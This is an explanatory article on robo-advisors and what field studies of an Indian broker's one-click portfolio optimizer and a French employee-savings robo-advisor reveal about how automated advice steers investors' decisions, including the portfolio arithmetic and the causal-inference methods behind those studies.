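# Robo-advisors and what they show about AI steering human decisions

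## What robo-advisors do and how their influence is measured

A robo-advisor is an automated service that recommends an investment portfolio, manages one, or both. Clients answer questions online, and an algorithm turns their answers into a mix of funds, mostly cheap ones that track a market index. Two of the best-known American firms, Betterment and Wealthfront, date from 2008. Such services have not displaced human financial advisers, as early forecasts predicted they would, but banks and fund companies have adopted the technology. When the investment research firm Morningstar (2025) reviewed 16 large US providers, it found only one that still offered no access to a human. Price remains a main attraction. The median provider in that review charged 0.25% of assets a year, or $125 on $50,000, while a traditional adviser charges about 1%, or $500.

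Brookings, the Washington research institute, uses "robo-advisor" more broadly, for any software that gives financial advice automatically, including apps that plan a budget, pay down credit cards or prepare a tax return. Investment services came first and are still the best known. They also suit the study of influence unusually well, because the provider has dated, numerical records of both its recommendation, such as 60% in stocks, and what the client then did, which is rare for other kinds of software advice.

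### From questionnaire to portfolio

A 35-year-old client with $20,000 to invest for retirement begins with a questionnaire, because US and European rules require the provider to learn enough about her before advising, as Bianchi and Brière explain in *Robo-Advising* (2021), a review of the research. The questionnaire covers her age, finances, goals and when she will need the money. It also covers her attitude to risk, including how she feels about losses and whether she would sell if prices fell. Risk tolerance is her willingness to live with losses, and risk capacity is her ability to absorb them, so a wealthy but nervous client has low tolerance and high capacity.

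Providers ask different questions to assess risk. Morningstar found that questionnaires ranged from a handful of questions to more than a dozen, and Betterment's looks mainly at capacity to take risk. The resulting score is a rough measurement. Bianchi and Brière cite an experiment in which Marinelli and Mazzoli sent three banks' questionnaires to 100 potential investors. Only 23% received a consistent risk profile across all three.

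The score places the client on a scale, with six steps at E-Trade, eight at Fidelity Go and 20 at Wealthfront, and each step has its own portfolio. If she lands in the middle, the service might propose 60% stocks and 40% bonds. At E-Trade or Wells Fargo, she could move only one step up or down. Once she accepts, that mix becomes her target allocation. She transfers the money and the service buys the funds.

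After that, price changes move the portfolio away from its target. If her stocks gain 30% while her bonds stay flat, she holds $15,600 in stocks and $8,000 in bonds, and her equity share (the percentage of the portfolio in stocks) has risen to 66%. Most services rebalance when a major holding drifts by a set amount, such as 5 percentage points. Here the algorithm would sell $1,440 of stocks and buy bonds with the proceeds. Some services only send an alert and wait for the client to approve the trade. The target itself usually stays the same until she changes it or retakes the questionnaire, though Betterment and Vanguard Digital Advisor offer portfolios whose equity share falls as the goal gets closer.

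### The arithmetic behind the recommendation

Robo-advisors often turn a client's risk score into a portfolio with mean-variance optimization, a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It uses estimates of each asset's expected return, each asset's volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns), and the correlation between each pair of assets, which runs from −1 when they always move in opposite directions to 1 when they always move together. The algorithm calculates the mix of assets with the highest expected return at each level of risk. The robo-advisor then uses the client's score to choose one of those mixes.

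Correlation is what makes the method more than a ranking of assets. Consider two stocks, each with a volatility of 30%, and a correlation of 0.3 between them. An investor puts half her money in each. The variance of the portfolio, which is the square of its volatility, comes to

(0.5² × 0.30²) + (0.5² × 0.30²) + (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.0585

and the square root of that is about 0.24. So the portfolio has a volatility of 24%, although each stock alone has 30%, because a bad year for one stock is often a better year for the other. At a correlation of 1 the figure would stay at 30%. Ten such stocks in equal parts would bring it down to about 18%. No number of them could bring it below about 16%, since the part of the risk that all of them share remains.

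If both stocks have an expected return of 8%, so does the half-and-half portfolio, so the investor gets lower risk without a lower expected return. The Sharpe ratio measures this gain by dividing the return above the risk-free rate by the volatility. With a risk-free rate of 3%, each stock alone has a Sharpe ratio of 5/30, or 0.17, and the portfolio has a ratio of 5/24, or 0.21.

The share of a client's money that should go into stocks depends partly on her answers. In the simplest case, she divides her money between one diversified stock fund and one riskless asset. Her best share in stocks is the fund's expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by the product of the fund's variance and a number for her risk aversion. If the fund has an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, a client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 77% in stocks, and a client with a risk aversion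 of 4 should hold 39%. If the provider lowers its return forecast by one percentage point, the first client's share drops to 62%. Nobody can observe risk aversion or future returns directly, so these exact-looking percentages depend on a good deal of judgment.

That sensitivity may help explain why providers disagree so much. In a comparison by Boreiko and Massarotti, reported by Bianchi and Brière, 53 robo-advisors in the United States and Germany proposed an average equity share of 56% for a "moderate" investor in 2019, but individual proposals ranged from 14% to 100%. That range was much wider than the gap between the averages for conservative and aggressive investors, which were 35% and 73%. A client's choice of provider can therefore affect her portfolio more than what she tells the provider about herself. The differences came mainly from the provider's own expertise in each asset class,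 which Boreiko and Massarotti measured by the share of its funds in that class.

Human advisers have a similar influence on their clients. Foerster and colleagues, whose study appears in the same review, examined about 10,000 Canadian advisers and 800,000 clients. The clients' own characteristics, such as age, income and risk tolerance, explained 12% of the variation in how much risk they took. Adding the adviser's identity raised that to 30%.

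Robo-advisors use little artificial intelligence in the current sense. Beketov, Lehmann and Wittke surveyed 219 robo-advisors in 28 countries and found that 40% used Markowitz's method or a variant of it, 27% matched clients to sample portfolios with a fixed grid, and 14% used constant weights. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) reports that newer services increasingly add machine learning and chatbots to these methods. In October 2026 the US platform M1 launched an AI assistant that it has registered as a fiduciary adviser, which has a legal duty to act in the client's interest (Nasr, *The Largest Robo-Advisors by AUM (2026)*). Many people also ask general-purpose chatbots about money.

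### Degrees of control

For the study of influence, the most telling difference between services is what happens when the client does nothing.

| Arrangement | The client's part | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-only service | Decides on each recommendation and places the trades herself | The portfolio stays as it was |
| One-click execution | Approves a whole batch of trades with a single confirmation | The portfolio stays as it was |
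| Default execution | May change or cancel the recommendation | The recommended trades go ahead |
| Delegated management | Agrees to a target allocation once | The algorithm keeps trading toward the target |

An early field study examined an Indian broker's portfolio optimizer, which clients could use with one click. Under every arrangement, clients can still override the system, meaning they can ignore, alter or reverse what it recommends or does. With delegated management, they usually do this by changing the target or leaving the service.

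Whether a client's portfolio shows that she was persuaded depends on how the service carries out its advice. If the service only gives advice, a client who follows it has read a recommendation and made the effort to act on it, so she was probably persuaded. If the service carries out its recommendations by default, she may have the same portfolio because she agreed or because she never opened the message. Brookings interprets the research as favoring plans that investors agree to and software then carries out, because people lose interest in advice that requires continuous effort. It also says full automation raises questions about freedom of choice and consent.

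A hybrid service combines automated portfolio management with access to a human adviser. Providers add the human partly to attract clients with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person. The brokerage Edward Jones, a recent entrant, is building its hybrid service on its network of branch advisers (Shaw, 2026, *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo*). But early in 2026 Schwab dropped the tier of its robo-advisor with unlimited access to financial planners and moved those clients to the standard service.

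Hybrid services make the market hard to measure. Morningstar estimates that US digital-advice assets were between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024. That is about 2% of the $36.8 trillion US retail market, which it defines as investors with between $100,000 and $5 million. Condor Capital, a wealth manager, put the industry above $1 trillion in late 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Best Robo-Advisors* (2024).

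Company figures are more recent, but their totals cover more than automated investment advice. Wealthfront (2026) announced a record $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April 2026, which it split on its earnings call into $51.7 billion of advisory assets and $44.9 billion of cash. Nasr, using Vanguard's regulatory filing, reports that the firm's advice arm managed $344.6 billion at the end of 2025. That total includes its service with human advisers, and Vanguard could trade without asking clients first on only $120.7 billion of it. The last separate figure for its mainly automated service, from June 2024, was a little over $19 billion.

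### Steering, manipulation and welfare

A system steers a person when its output or design changes their decision, whether or not the change serves them. For example, a robo-advisor steers a client who owns a single stock if she sells half of it after reading its explanation of why holding one stock is riskier than holding twenty. Manipulation is steering that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons, such as hiding a fee or playing on a client's fear of missing out to make her trade.

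Feng and colleagues describe several ways a robo-advisor's business model can bias its advice. The firm may favor its own funds, earn money from routing clients' orders, share revenue with affiliates, or design the sign-up process to sell premium services. A firm can fully disclose these incentives and give honest reasons for its advice, yet the advice can still be biased. In that case, it is steering that may serve the client badly.

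Defaults are harder to classify. Ally Invest puts clients by default into a portfolio that holds 30% cash and charges no advisory fee. Morningstar calls the cash level "egregious" because it will reduce long-term returns. A client may knowingly accept the cash to get the free service, or may never have looked at the allocation. The default steers clients who never looked, but whether it exploits a weakness depends on what they understood and how easily they could have switched.

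A change in behavior is also not the same as a gain in welfare, meaning that the person is better off by her own standards. Brookings gives the example of a service that improves people's portfolios but leads them to save less, which could leave them worse off overall. The algorithm often cannot detect such effects because it rarely accounts for savings held elsewhere. Bianchi and Brière treat the effect of robo-advice on welfare as an open question. To answer it, a researcher would need to know the client's preferences and what she would otherwise have done with the money. Some clients mainly want peace of mind, which investment returns do not measure.

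Better returns are also weak evidence of good advice because a portfolio with more stocks will usually earn more in a rising market, as compensation for the extra risk. The Sharpe ratio adjusts returns for volatility, but it doesn't measure whether the amount of risk suits the client. A portfolio with an excellent Sharpe ratio can still be wrong for someone who needs the money next year.

### Separating the service's effect from its users

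Simply comparing people who use a robo-advisor with people who do not gives a misleading measure of its influence, because people choose whether to sign up. Adopters may be richer, more interested in investing or more comfortable with software, and any of these could shape their portfolios without help from an algorithm. The timing of sign-up also distorts the comparison. For example, someone who joins after receiving a bonus would have invested it anyway, and a person who signs up after a terrible year will probably see better results in the next one, whatever they do.

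To measure how much advice changes decisions, researchers can randomly assign people different advice, so that the groups differ beforehand only by chance. Suppose one group is advised to hold 40% stocks and the other 60%, and they end up holding 45% and 55%. The 20-point difference in advice has produced a 10-point difference in holdings, a pass-through of 50%. Brookings points out that such trials are difficult to run with financial advice, and the data often cover only months or a few years of a plan that should run for decades.

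When clients weren't randomly assigned to a robo-advisor, researchers can compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose adopters raise their equity share from 50% to 60% in the year they join, while similar non-adopters go from 45% to 49%. The estimated effect of the service is 6 percentage points, the adopters' 10-point rise minus the non-adopters' 4-point rise. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the service, which is wrong if adopters joined because of something that would have changed their investments anyway, such as a bonus.

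An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone who received an offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not. For example, a provider might offer its service to a random half of its customers, and one in five might accept. If the average equity share is then 2 percentage points higher in that half than in the other, the effect of the offer is 2 points. Dividing by one fifth gives an average effect of 10 points among those who accepted, assuming the offer did not affect those who declined.

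Researchers can also use account minimums to measure a robo-advisor's influence. Bank of America required $5,000 to open an account with its robo-advisor, according to Bianchi and Brière. People with $4,900 to invest resemble people with $5,100 in nearly every respect except access, so a jump in behavior at the cutoff probably comes from the service. The result applies only to people near the cutoff, and the comparison fails if the keenest customers find another $100 to qualify.

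All of these methods need detailed records, and most of the field data come from the providers, some of whose employees co-author the research. Marie Brière, who heads the Investor Research Center at the asset manager Amundi, has studied a French robo-advisor for employee savings plans with the economist Milo Bianchi. Insiders know how a service works, and without their cooperation researchers couldn't get many of these records. But a provider can decide which outsiders see its data, and it has little reason to help with a study that might embarrass it, so the published results may overrepresent services that did well. The records also tend to cover only activity on the platform. Researchers usually can't follow a client after she closes her account, and the data may never have included her savings at another bank.

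## An Indian broker's one-click portfolio optimizer

In July 2015 a large Indian brokerage with more than 800,000 retail accounts gave its clients a free tool called Portfolio Optimizer. It examined the stocks a client owned, proposed a better diversified portfolio, and could place all the necessary trades with one click. The firm's records made possible one of the first field studies of a robo-advisor, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019). It found that clients who had held few stocks ended up with more of them, lower volatility and better returns, while clients who already held many stocks traded more and ended up with fewer.

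The study's detailed figures appear in a February 2018 working paper of the same title (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018). Some of its conclusions changed in the journal version, which is the better guide where the two differ.

### How the tool works

Most robo-advisors buy funds, but Portfolio Optimizer handles only individual Indian stocks. When a client opens it from her online account, the tool loads the stocks she already owns, though she can enter others. It can also add as many as 15 heavily traded stocks from a list that the broker picks each day without a strict rule. It then uses mean-variance optimization to look for the combination with the highest Sharpe ratio. Clients can ask for a particular level of risk or return instead, but did so less than 5% of the time.

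The median user held 12 stocks, and adding 15 makes 27, or 351 pairs whose correlations the tool must estimate. It uses three years of daily prices, which D'Acunto and colleagues concede may be too little for stable results. Two techniques limit the effect of estimation errors. Shrinkage pulls extreme estimates toward more typical values, because extreme ones are often flukes. The tool also rules out short sales, in which an investor sells borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. If it would otherwise recommend betting against a stock, the best permitted holding is zero, so it proposes selling any shares the user owns.

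The broker's own research team supplied the expected returns, as D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) explain in *Robo-Advising*. The tool's recommendations therefore reflected the firm's opinions about which stocks would do well, even though they looked purely mathematical. According to the working paper, the tool probably also favored stocks that had risen strongly in the preceding years.

The client then sees a chart of the efficient frontier, the curve showing the highest expected return available at each level of risk. The chart marks her current portfolio and the proposed one, so she can see how far hers falls short. She can change the proposal, ignore it, or click once to place all the trades as a batch, and she doesn't have to add any money.

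The single click may matter a great deal. In an early draft, D'Acunto and colleagues contrast the optimizer with unbiased advice that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied in 2012. Very few investors followed that advice, least of all those who most needed it, possibly because they had to work out how to act on it themselves. The contrast is suggestive, but the Indian study has no group that received the same recommendations without the button, so it cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of easy execution.

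### What changed after the first use

About 4% of the clients who traded during the study period, from April 2015 to January 2017, used the tool. They resembled other clients in age, sex and years with the broker, but they had larger holdings (an average of 1.1 million rupees, against 0.43 million for non-users) and traded more (an average of 186 trades, against 122). Butt (2019) notes in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising (Digest summary)*, written for the CFA Institute, that all the clients in the sample were already receiving advice from human advisers. The early draft reported that users called their advisers more often than other clients did, while the published article finds that the two groups had similar earlier contact with advisers.

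The main analysis compares each client in the month before she first used the tool with the same client in the month after. This removes the influence of anything fixed about her, such as her education. A client counts as a user once she runs the optimizer, so the results show how portfolios changed after clients consulted it. They don't measure pass-through, because they leave out how much of each proposal the client carried out.

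The change looks trivial across all users, at 0.16 extra stocks per client. The effects are much larger, and run in opposite directions, when clients are grouped by how many stocks they held beforehand.

| After first use | Clients who had held 1 or 2 stocks | Clients who had held more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks | Roughly doubled | Fell |
| Share of clients who added stocks | 38% | 22% |
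| Share of clients who cut stocks | 5% | 24% |
| Volatility relative to the market | Fell most | Fell a little |
| Return relative to the market | Rose | No significant change |
| Trading fees | No significant change | Rose |
| Days with a login | Rose | Rose |

Clients with three to ten stocks fall in between, and those who started with more stocks added fewer. This is largely because adding stocks reduces risk less when a portfolio already holds many. With equal holdings of stocks like those in the earlier example (30% volatility, correlations of 0.3), going from two stocks to four lowers the portfolio's volatility from 24% to 21%, while going from 12 to 24 lowers it only from 18% to 17%.

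The doubling is an average, though. Most clients with one or two stocks stood to gain the most from diversifying, but they added no stocks in the following month, even with a free tool that took a single click. The 38% who did add stocks must have added several each.

The working paper measures risk as a portfolio's volatility minus the market's. Across all users, this excess fell by about 2 percentage points in annualized terms. In slides for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, D'Acunto and colleagues say that less diversified clients cut their risk by more than 50%. That figure probably refers to the excess over the market, because the working paper's chart shows an annualized drop of at most about 5 points for clients with one or two stocks, far too little to halve their total volatility.

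The two versions of the study differ on clients with more than ten stocks. The working paper's summary reports that the tool "barely affects diversification" for them, while the published article finds that they held fewer stocks and their volatility still fell somewhat. D'Acunto and Rossi later wrote that the tool did not improve these clients' volatility, which fits the working paper better. The published result is plausible, since an optimizer can lower risk by resizing holdings and dropping stocks that mostly duplicate others. The published article also seems to show gains for a wider range of clients. The working paper's summary limits the gains to clients with fewer than five stocks, while Butt's account of the article extends them to clients with fewer than ten.

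The improvement in returns is harder to explain, because diversification lowers risk but gives no general reason to expect higher returns. Relative to the market, users' portfolios did better by an average of 0.5 percentage points in the month after they ran the tool, and the least diversified clients accounted for most of the gain. One month is a very short test, especially for a tool that favored stocks that had recently risen. If those stocks happened to keep rising in 2016, the optimizer would appear to work whether or not its forecasts were any good.

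### More trading, and who earned from it

Average trading fees rose by 155 rupees a month, or about 15%. The increase was significant only among clients who were already well diversified. D'Acunto and Rossi report that these clients' returns after fees declined on average, since their returns before fees did not improve. The sums were small, as an extra 155 rupees a month would come to about 0.17% of users' average holdings per year.

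Some of the extra trading probably came from following the advice. A client with a dozen stocks may need a dozen trades to reach the proposed weights, while a client with one or two needs only a few. The FDIC slides also attribute the extra trading to repeated use, stating that the most diversified clients "use the optimizer too often". The median user ran the tool only once, but about 2,000 requests arrived in an average week and only about 1,200 came from first-time users, so a minority of users may have kept re-optimizing.

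Clients also paid more attention after adopting the optimizer, logging in on about one more day a month than their previous average of about ten, regardless of how many stocks they held. It is unclear whether this helped them. Attention could lead a client to correct a bad portfolio, but it also gives an active trader more occasions to trade.

In *Discussion on “The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising”*, presented at a conference in May 2018, the finance researcher Li An observes that a true follower of Markowitz would hold a diversified portfolio and leave it alone, while a broker that charges for trades would want the opposite. According to the working paper, the broker offered the tool because its technology team thought it was ready and wanted to market it as a free service. The firm earned more from the clients who least needed the tool, but nothing in the study suggests that it deceived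 anyone, and clients could look up how the tool calculated its weights.

An proposes judging the tool by the Sharpe ratio after fees. On that measure, clients with one or two stocks probably gained, because their volatility fell and their returns rose without a significant increase in fees. Clients with more than ten stocks gained only if the small reduction in volatility outweighed the extra fees.

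### Three biases in buying and selling

D'Acunto and colleagues also examined three habits that earlier research had found among individual investors. The best known is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell stocks that have gained more readily than stocks that have lost. Two proportions measure it:

Proportion of gains realized = gains realized ÷ (gains realized + paper gains)

Proportion of losses realized = losses realized ÷ (losses realized + paper losses)

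A paper gain is a gain on a stock that the client still holds. Suppose she has eight stocks that have risen since she bought them and five that have fallen. If she sells two that have risen and one that has fallen, she realizes 2/8 (25%) of her gains and 1/5 (20%) of her losses. Her disposition effect is the difference, 5 percentage points.

Before clients used the tool, the gap averaged about 2 percentage points. Afterward it was about 0.6 points smaller, a fall of 30%. The gap looks small because the calculation includes days without a sale, when both proportions are zero. More frequent selling would widen a gap measured this way, so the decline is more notable given that many users were trading more.

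The rank effect is the tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio while ignoring those in the middle. For the best performers, the measure is

(best sold ÷ (best sold + best not sold)) − (middle sold ÷ (middle sold + middle not sold))

and the one for the worst performers has the same form. Clients sold about 22% of their best performers before adoption. The tendency to single these stocks out fell by 5.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. Clients had shown little inclination to sell their worst performers, and that did not change. The finding overlaps with the fall in the disposition effect, since a portfolio's best performer has usually made a gain.

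Trend chasing means buying stocks because they have just gone up. The study looks at the five business days before each purchase and calculates

days with a price rise ÷ (days with a price rise + days with a price fall)

On average, the stocks that clients bought had risen on 2.45 of those five days, close to what chance would produce. After adoption, the figure fell by 0.03 days, or about 1%. The change is statistically significant, but clients had done little trend chasing beforehand.

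The working paper also reports that the most biased clients were the most likely to improve. Among clients who showed a disposition effect beforehand, it declined for about 60% of those with the mildest bias and almost 85% of those with the strongest. This is weak evidence that the tool helped the people who needed it most, because people with extreme scores in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, even if nothing about them has changed.

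### Learning or automatic correction

Clients may have learned to trade better, or the optimizer's trades alone may have lowered the average measured bias. The tool doesn't use the price a client paid for a stock, so it doesn't keep a losing stock just to wait for the price to recover. Counting its trades with hers lowers her measured bias even if her own habits don't change.

A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole effect. Suppose a client's own trades keep a gap of 2 points and the optimizer's trades have none. If the optimizer places 30% of her trades, the gap falls to 1.4 points, which is the decline the study found. That share is quite possible, since the median user placed 45 trades in 22 months, or about two a month, while a single click can place more than ten. The working paper's measures pool both kinds of trade. A better test would look only at the trades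 clients chose themselves.

If clients were learning, their biases might also keep shrinking, but the records cover too short a period to check. In slides from May 2018, D'Acunto and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effects are permanent. They also leave open whether the tool changed clients' preferences or made clients more aware of the ones they already had.

An finds it hard to see why one recommendation about diversification would change how people sell. The working paper treats the disposition effect as a mistaken belief that winners will fall and losers will recover. As An points out, the leading explanations involve preferences instead, such as the satisfaction of locking in a gain. Seeing a chart of risk and return gives investors no reason to find locking in a gain less satisfying. An suggests that excitement about a new tool may explain some of the changes, and asks whether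 they can last.

How much influence the tool had depends on whether clients learned from it or its own trades produced the improvement. A client who has learned to sell her losing investments will keep doing so after she stops using the optimizer. If the improvement came from the tool's trades, it ends when she goes back to choosing for herself, which matters because half of the users ran the tool only once.

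### The missed-call comparison

The before-and-after figures may partly reflect when clients adopted the optimizer, since a client who has just decided to take investing more seriously might try it and might have bought more stocks anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore used the broker's promotional campaign, in which the firm asked its human advisers to phone clients on certain days and promote the tool. The firm's records show which calls went through.

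The treated clients answered an adviser's call and used the optimizer during it. The controls were clients whom advisers called on the same day but who did not pick up and did not use the tool in the next 30 days. The study compares the two groups using difference-in-differences.

| Outcome | Before and after, all users | Treated clients compared with missed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks | +0.16 | +0.34, not significant |
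| Monthly volatility relative to the market | −0.6 points | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Monthly return relative to the market | +0.5 points | +3.1 points |
| Monthly trading fees | +155 rupees | +319 rupees, borderline |
| Days a month with a login | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disposition effect | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Rank effect, best performers | −5.7 points | −5.8 points |
| Trend chasing, in days out of five | −0.03 | −0.07 |

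The fall in volatility, the main benefit expected from diversification, disappears in the study's most careful comparison. Clients with few stocks did add more, as in the larger sample, but no fall in volatility appears among them either. The sample may be too small to show one. With 509 clients, the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, so a true fall of 0.6 points is just about compatible with the result. Still, this comparison doesn't support the claim that the tool made portfolios safer.

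The estimated return advantage of 3.1 percentage points a month would compound to about 44% a year, which no diversification tool could plausibly deliver. Either chance played a large part, or the treated clients differed from the controls in ways unrelated to the optimizer.

The two groups certainly differed in their willingness to try the tool. D'Acunto and colleagues argue correctly that advisers chose both groups in the same way, so any bias in whom they called affects both equally. But clients also chose whether to answer. Those who answered may have been more interested in investing, and An notes that some people ignore their broker's calls because they don't want the advice. The treated group then excludes everyone who answered but declined to try the tool, and the control group excludes everyone who tried it in the following month. Both exclusions widen the gap in willingness.

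An intention-to-treat analysis would have avoided part of this problem by comparing everyone who answered the phone with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool, but it would not have removed the differences between people who pick up and people who don't. Matching users with similar non-users, which An also suggested, would at least remove the effect of changes that applied to all clients at the time.

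The call itself may also have changed clients' behavior. Treated clients talked to a human adviser that day, while the controls did not. The working paper argues that advisers already phone their clients frequently, so if human advice changed behavior, it would have done so earlier. But a call in which an adviser walks a client through a new tool may be more persuasive than a routine one. Clients' demand for human advice also rose after they adopted the optimizer, according to the authors' slides. Some of the effect that the study attributes to the algorithm may therefore have come from the advisers who promoted it.

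## A French savings-plan adviser whose alerts can be ignored

The Indian broker's clients received advice only when they opened the optimizer. A robo-advisor for French employee savings plans also emails clients when their portfolios drift too far from the target allocation, but they can ignore these emails. Bianchi and Brière (2026) studied the robo-advisor's effects in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, using records from January 2016 to June 2021. Alerts made clients far more likely to rebalance, but clients still did not act on more than half of them. This inaction cost them only about 0.05% a year on average. An earlier draft, *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), has data only up to November 2018 but includes several tests that the final article leaves out.

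### The plans and the people who signed up

Employees in these plans receive a sum each year as part of their pay and divide it among funds that their employer has selected. They usually cannot withdraw it for five years or until retirement. The asset manager Amundi runs the plans. Employees had no dedicated investment advice until Amundi introduced the robo-advisor in August 2017. Employers decide whether to offer the service, and employees who want it pay a small fee.

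The robo-advisor asks the employee about risk, financial knowledge and investment horizon, then proposes a mix of the funds she could already choose. She sees the proposal next to her current portfolio. If she accepts, the service places the trades for her. It is advice-only in the sense that nothing changes without her approval.

By November 2018, employers had offered the service to 646,884 people. About 190,000 of them began signing up, and 14,635 subscribed, which is 2% of those with access and 8% of those who began. The people who began and then declined are the study's main comparison group. Bianchi and Brière report that before the launch, subscribers and decliners both held 16% of their savings in stocks, but subscribers had smaller accounts (€14,145 on average, against €21,010) and were more often men (72%, against 64%).

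In the 2022 draft, people were more likely to subscribe the more the recommended equity share differed from their current one, especially if it was higher. Every additional 27 percentage points of proposed equity (one standard deviation) went with a 4.3-point higher chance of subscribing, when the average chance was 7%. Brière told Inquire Europe, an investment research association on whose board she sits, that this was "quite surprising" and that clients seemed to trust the advice. A simpler explanation, also given in the draft, is that few people will pay for a service that leaves their portfolio almost unchanged. Some subscribers had probably already decided to take more risk and wanted help doing it.

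Brière and Bianchi contrast this pattern with human advisers, who are said to win clients by agreeing with them. They cite *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), an audit study in which trained auditors with different portfolios visited advisers. The advisers encouraged clients who chased past returns, but they also pushed expensive, actively managed funds on clients who already had cheap, diversified portfolios. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025) reports that in more than 450 such visits, advisers suggested a change of strategy 67% of the time and encouraged more of the current strategy 13% of the time. Human advisers were evidently willing to disagree with clients, particularly when the client's strategy would have earned the adviser less.

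### The risk-score cutoff test

Subscribers' equity share, which had averaged 22%, rose by about 3 percentage points more than that of clients who declined the service. In a follow-up, *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that almost all of the change came at sign-up. Clients who had held no stocks raised their equity share by 13.5 points, while those who had held 22.5% raised it by 1.3 points. But clients chose whether to sign up, so these figures don't isolate the influence of the advice.

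The 2022 draft has a better test. The service scores each client from 1 to 10, to two decimal places, based mainly on her attitude to risk and her experience with financial products. For any investment horizon, the recommended equity share jumps when the score reaches 2, 4, 6 or 8. A client who scores 3.95 has given almost the same answers as one who scores 4.05, but the second receives a riskier recommendation.

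Brière and Bianchi looked at about 5,000 cases in which the score fell within half a point of a cutoff. Because the equity share rises gradually with the score, they estimated the additional jump at the cutoff. Clients just above the cutoff ended up with an equity share about 5 percentage points higher than clients just below it, compared with an average share of 15.7%. The jump was about half a percentage point larger for each additional year of a client's investment horizon.

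This is unusually clean evidence of steering, because a trivial difference in answers cannot explain a 5-point difference in stocks. If Amundi had set its cutoffs at 3 and 5, some of the same people would have had different portfolios. In the month before they subscribed, those above the cutoff held only 0.6 points more in stocks than those below it, a difference that could easily be chance. In accounts that the same people kept outside the service, the gap was 3.5 points, also not significant, but this second check is weak because the margin of error was about 7 points either way.

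The test includes only people who subscribed, and riskier proposals attracted more subscribers, a problem that the first check only partly removes. Some clients just above a cutoff may have signed up because the proposal contained more stocks, and they may already have been keener on stocks. Comparing everyone who received a score, including those who declined, would avoid this problem. The draft also does not report how far the recommendation jumps at each cutoff, so the pass-through remains unknown.

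The test also doesn't show that the higher risk suited the clients who took it. As far as the service can tell, two people with nearly identical answers have nearly identical needs. If one received the ideal portfolio, the other's was probably wrong by several points, and the data don't show which. The right level of risk depends on savings outside the plan too, and households with access to these plans keep only about 20% of their financial wealth in them, on average. A client whose other savings are all in cash might want more stocks in the plan than one who already owns shares elsewhere.

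### What the alerts changed

The service sends an alert when, for at least one type of fund,

|current share − target share| > threshold

or when a measure of the portfolio's overall risk moves too far from its target. Amundi keeps the thresholds confidential. The email tells the client about the discrepancy and suggests that she log in. Once she does, the service proposes trades that would restore the target and carries them out if she agrees. Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year. According to the draft, a second email follows a month later if the portfolio is still off target, and then the emails stop.

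A large market move can lead people to trade even without an email. To separate the email's effect from the market's, Bianchi and Brière applied the alert rule to the decliners and identified the months in which each would have received an alert as a subscriber. Each decliner's target was the portfolio she held when she completed the questionnaire. The table compares months with an alert, real or hypothetical, to other months.

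| Outcome | Decliners (no email) | Subscribers (email) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins that month | +0.14, not significant | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Probability of rebalancing | +10 points | +40 points | +30 points |
| Distance from target equity share, month before to month after | +4.0 points | −0.6 points | −4.6 points |

The market move that would have triggered an alert left decliners' equity share about 4 points further from its target, while subscribers ended up slightly closer to theirs than before the move. On average, then, the alerts cancelled the latest drift but did little to correct earlier drift. Part of the 4.6-point difference comes from how the study defines a target. Subscribers had agreed to theirs, but the target for decliners was just the portfolio they held on a certain day, which they may never have meant to keep.

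Two other comparisons suggest that the content of the alert mattered. Amundi sent a different email to clients who had not completed a questionnaire required by regulators, and that reminder did not bring portfolios closer to their targets. The 2022 draft compared subscribers who had drifted just far enough to get an alert with those who had drifted slightly less. The subscribers who got the alert ended up 1.3 points closer to their target equity share. This estimate does not rely on decliners, and it is smaller partly because people near the threshold had less drift to correct.

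After subscribing, clients logged in to their accounts about 0.28 more times per month, compared with an average of once, and the increase remained when the study left out the month of sign-up. They also changed their allocation more often, but only in response to the service's recommendations. They made as many trades on their own initiative as before. In Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), an interview about the study, Bianchi compares the alerts to a fitness tracker that makes people notice their habits, and suggests that clients may learn from them. The study doesn't test this, and clients who rebalance only when an email prompts them may simply have learned to respond to emails.

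### When clients overrode the advice

Subscribers rebalanced in about 44% of the months in which they received an alert. When they rebalanced, they followed the service's recommendation about 85% of the time. If that rate also holds for alert months, clients carried out roughly 37% of alerts as proposed. The 85% may be somewhat inflated because it also covers rebalancing in months without an alert. Those months possibly include the month of sign-up, when accepting the first proposal would count as following the service. No subscriber had quit in the draft's data, which cover about the first 15 months.

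This is high compliance compared with the German brokerage trial that D'Acunto and colleagues contrasted with the Indian optimizer. In *Good Financial Advice* (2011), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues report that only 5% of about 8,000 randomly chosen customers accepted an offer of free, unbiased advice. Most of those who accepted ignored the recommendations completely, and more than a third traded against them. The German advice was much harder to follow because it would have replaced 75% of the average customer's portfolio. A French client only had to approve a correction toward a mix she had already accepted. The French figures also exclude the 98% of employees who never subscribed.

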